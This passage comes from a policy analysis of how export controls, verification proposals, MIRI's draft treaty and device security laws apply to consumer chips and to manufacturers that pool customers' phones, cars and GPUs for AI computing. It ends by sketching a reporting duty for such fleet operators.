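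Erich Grunewald examined the importance of this exception in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that predates GPT-5. Grunewald found it likely that Chinese companies were already using gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. News reports described workshops that fitted the cards with more memory or rebuilt them for datacenters. A high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a datacenter chip and offered three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. Grunewald expected datacenter chips to train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025 and five times faster by 2035.

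Grunewald estimated that a well-funded Chinese buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. That would be enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the leading developers. The cards would have at most a fifth of the computing capacity of the AI chips that China was likely to make itself. Better enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third. Grunewald advised BIS to keep the distinction between datacenter and consumer chips for now, because chip designers can easily work around technical definitions. Grunewald also advised BIS to refuse the exception to blacklisted buyers and for any future card that suits large AI jobs.

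Grunewald's scenarios end with the cards in a datacenter, where they would again be at a fixed site that uses a lot of electricity. Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, so they have little effect on a pooled fleet. A company can send jobs to computers or cars already in other countries without importing anything. Ansari also notes that the controls themselves provide no way to check how anyone uses a chip after its sale.

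### The argument for exempting consumer chips

Onni Aarne and James Petrie make the fullest case for exempting consumer chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), they propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each datacenter AI chip, which could be used to prove to other countries what the chip had been doing or to prevent uses that break agreed rules. They think consumer graphics cards could probably do without one, provided governments make some effort to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any single buyer from stockpiling them.

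They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a government or large company used consumer cards on a large scale. They also doubt that enough cards exist for a major stockpile, and a buyer would be easier to notice as its share of the market grew. Criminals could still get small numbers of cards, but without access to a powerful model's parameters they could do only limited harm. If even small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, restricting new cards would achieve little, because nobody could recall the ones already sold.

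This reasoning applies well to a buyer but less well to a fleet operator, which does not have to buy anything. Inspecting datacenters would not reveal what the phones of the operator's customers were doing. The doubt about numbers is also weaker for a fleet, since the more than 100 million computers with RTX graphics have a combined computing capacity of 5 to 20 million H100-equivalents on paper.

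One of Aarne and Petrie's proposals, a small tax on general-purpose capability, could even increase manufacturers' control. The tax is meant to encourage companies to make more devices like game consoles, on which it is difficult to run arbitrary software. Such devices would be less useful to stockpilers and criminals, but their manufacturers could still run any software on them. Locking more devices would therefore increase the computing capacity that only fleet operators control.

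Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also seek to spare consumer hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they limit their verification plan to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end AI chips, partly because checking smaller amounts could intrude on people's own machines. A hundred RTX 4090 gaming cards equal about 33 H100s in rated performance, so a threshold of a few dozen H100s would cover a large internet café.

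Their definition is broader than the executive order's in that chips in many different places can count as one large cluster if a single entity controls them. A manufacturer's fleet might qualify, depending on what "controls" means when customers own the devices and the manufacturer holds the key that signs their software. Apple already controls a very large cluster if control includes the power to install a program, but if it covers only devices doing the manufacturer's work, Apple's phones become a cluster only when they start that work.

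### Registration above 16 H100-equivalents

The strictest detailed proposal comes from MIRI, an institute that advocates an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B used about half the computation at which the ban would begin, so it would have needed approval.

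The draft also sets a limit for hardware. Governments would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The drafters chose 16 partly by calculating how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training limits. At half of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

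10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2 years

An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but would take impractically long to reach the banned level. The limit is also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old game consoles would not exceed the limit.

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is very low for a fleet. About 1,060 phones at 30 TOPS reach it, as do 65 to 130 Teslas with AI4 computers or 48 RTX 4090 cards. If a phone's ordinary memory counts, 160 phones with 8 gigabytes each are enough. The limit applies only if the devices form a "networked cluster", which Scher and colleagues define as chips that meet any one of three conditions.

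One condition in the draft treaty is that the chips are in the same place. Cars on their owners' driveways do not meet it, but 130 new Teslas in a delivery lot apparently would, even though nobody is using them for computing. A real treaty would need an exception for such cases. The exceptions the draft mentions for self-driving vehicles concern the size of training runs, not the storage of chips.

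Another condition is a total bandwidth of more than 25 gigabits per second between separate machines. If this means the sum of all connections, 1,250 cars that each upload 20 megabits per second would reach it. But the drafters seem to have meant a single connection, because they justify the figure in their notes as higher than ordinary internet speeds. On that reading, no car would come close to meeting the condition.

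The draft also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Cars training one model together would clearly qualify. Cars that each processed a separate batch of documents for the same customer probably would too, even though they would exchange no data with each other. Cars that only received software updates would not. A fleet could therefore become a covered cluster overnight if it were put to a different use, even if its chips kept the same owners.

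It then couldn't comply, because nobody can move a million customers' cars into a declared facility. The draft also forbids governments to keep AI chips in so many places that inspectors can't monitor them all. In effect, the draft would prohibit pooling a fleet. It might also prohibit harmless uses. Google's system for training on phones could use up to 10,000 phones at once, which would be about 150 H100-equivalents with today's 30-TOPS phones. Yet training the Gboard model took only about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the amount at which the draft requires approval.

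### Whether the exemption can last

Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring consumer computers, which they think may be unworkable and would be morally undesirable even if it worked. But they worry that better algorithms will eventually make these computers dangerous. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, the computation needed to match GPT-4 would fall from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.1 × 10²², the amount used for Pluralis-8B, in about six years. They propose restricting research into better algorithms so that home computers never have to be monitored. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

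Aarne and Petrie disagree about how much this trend matters. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the leading models should stay ahead of anything trained on home computers. Their developers can then use them to build defences, such as better tools for police and intelligence agencies. In this view, rules need to cover the leading models of the day but can let older abilities spread.

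The dispute is about whether some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as harmful after better models appeared, unless those models had produced an effective defence. Exempting consumer chips is sustainable only if defences keep up. Otherwise the exemption would eventually have to end, first for fleet operators, because they hold far more capacity than any hobbyist.

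### Remedies for scattered hardware

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI concludes that hardware spread over many sites, each below the reporting limits, could still be used to pass the legal thresholds for training, at extra cost. Rahman modelled small groups of datacenter chips, not phones or cars, so the finding says little about device fleets. The assessment of possible remedies is more useful here:

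| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
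| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry would record who owns each chip and every sale. To check a chip's location, servers in known places would send it coded messages and time its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. Many existing chips lack the firmware for this. A registry of fleets would be easier to set up, since manufacturers already know roughly how many devices they have sold. Location checks would be pointless for phones and cars, which are supposed to be scattered, and they would reveal where the owners live.

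Whistleblower programs need no new technology. Rahman suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports in the same way. Rahman expects these programs to work well against scattered datacenter chips, which need many technicians. A fleet operator would have far fewer potential informants.

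The draft treaty already includes the memory limit that Rahman recommends. Rahman estimates that the limit would make breaking the rules about 50 percent more expensive for a model at the EU's threshold. The limit would add little for phones, which already have too little memory to train large models.

Inspections have long been part of arms control. From 2011 until the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, the United States and Russia each inspected the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. For a fleet, inspectors would examine the manufacturer's servers.

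### Security laws for devices and vehicles

Detailed security rules apply to fleets. Lawmakers wrote them to keep intruders out, so the rules make botnets harder to build but leave manufacturers largely free to decide what their devices run.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, including phones, computers, television boxes and household robots. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known flaws that an attacker could exploit, and they must normally supply security updates for at least five years. From September 11, 2026, they must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, even in products already sold. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The television boxes that made up BadBox 2.0 and Kimwolf would be illegal to sell under these rules, although authorities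 may struggle to stop small sellers who ship them from abroad.

One provision would also affect a manufacturer that wanted to pool its own devices, because it requires companies to provide security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible. Owners could then refuse a program that lends out their computer and still receive security updates. The EU's older ePrivacy Directive goes further by requiring a company to get consent before storing anything on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. Under that rule, a manufacturer would find it very hard to justify a hidden program that did work for its other customers.

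Cars fall under two United Nations regulations instead, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life and to report to the authorities at least once a year. Regulation 156 requires them to record the purpose of each software update and the vehicles it is meant for, check whether it affects any safety system, and inform the owner. A carmaker that sent out a program to pool its cars' computing power would therefore leave a record that officials could inspect. Officials would be checking for effects on safety and emissions, not for this use of computing power. But they might well have grounds to object in Tesla's case, because the computer that would do this work also helps to steer and brake the car.

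The United States does not take part in the UN system. Its closest equivalent is a Commerce Department rule from January 2025 that bans the sale of passenger cars if their software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks comes from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connection hardware follows in model year 2030. The department was worried about spying and sabotage, but the rule also makes it much harder for a Chinese carmaker to build up a fleet on American roads that it could command from abroad. The rule does not apply to buses, phones or robot vacuum cleaners, or to what Tesla does with its own cars.

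### A reporting duty for fleet operators

None of these laws or bills requires a manufacturer to report that it is using its customers' devices for its own computing. The following outline of such a duty is analysis, not an existing proposal.

The duty would need separate tests for who has to register and who has to report. Computing capacity is a workable test for registration. The 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, without its location and network tests, would cover any company that can install software on at least about 3.3 million modern phones or 200,000 to 410,000 Teslas with AI4. Probably a few dozen companies worldwide would have to register. Each would state once a year how many devices it can update and which chips they contain.

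A full report should depend on use, because owning a large fleet is normal business. It would cover work that devices do for anyone other than their owners. Some of this is already common and harmless. Apple's Find My network, for example, uses strangers' iPhones to locate lost belongings. A limit of 10²³ operations a year would separate such cases from real pooling. If 10,000 phones trained keyboard models all year at 1 percent of their rated speed, they would stay just below it:

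10,000 × 30 trillion × 0.01 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²²

A pool of 300 million phones working at the same rate would pass the limit in about 19 minutes. Companies above the limit would report the number of devices, the total computation, whether it was for inference or training, whose models the devices ran, and how the devices' owners had consented.

Regulators would also need ways to check the reports, since reliance on self-reporting is already the weakness of the EU and Californian laws. Manufacturers could publish a log of every program they sign for their devices, much like Google's for its new training system, and researchers could compare it with what they find on phones they buy. Auditors would still need access to the servers that assign the jobs, because a log would show that a program exists but not necessarily what it computes. Employees who exposed a false statement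 would need legal protection.

This would cost most manufacturers little, because they already count their devices and record their updates. Audits would be expensive, but only companies that pooled devices on a large scale would have to pay for them. Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to keep the duty narrow. Fleet totals reveal nothing about individual owners, but tracking each device or recording what people ran on it would expose far more private activity than the risk so far justifies. For the same reason, owners who run models for themselves should be exempt, even though some will have powerful machines.

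Botnet operators would ignore such a duty, so governments would still need security laws and police to deal with them. Foreign manufacturers might ignore it too, unless governments made reporting a condition of selling devices in their country, much as the American rule on Chinese cars controls market access. The duty would be least effective where a government had itself secretly ordered the pooling. A British or Chinese manufacturer under such an order might have to file a false report at home, and only foreign researchers or a foreign regulator would be free to expose it.
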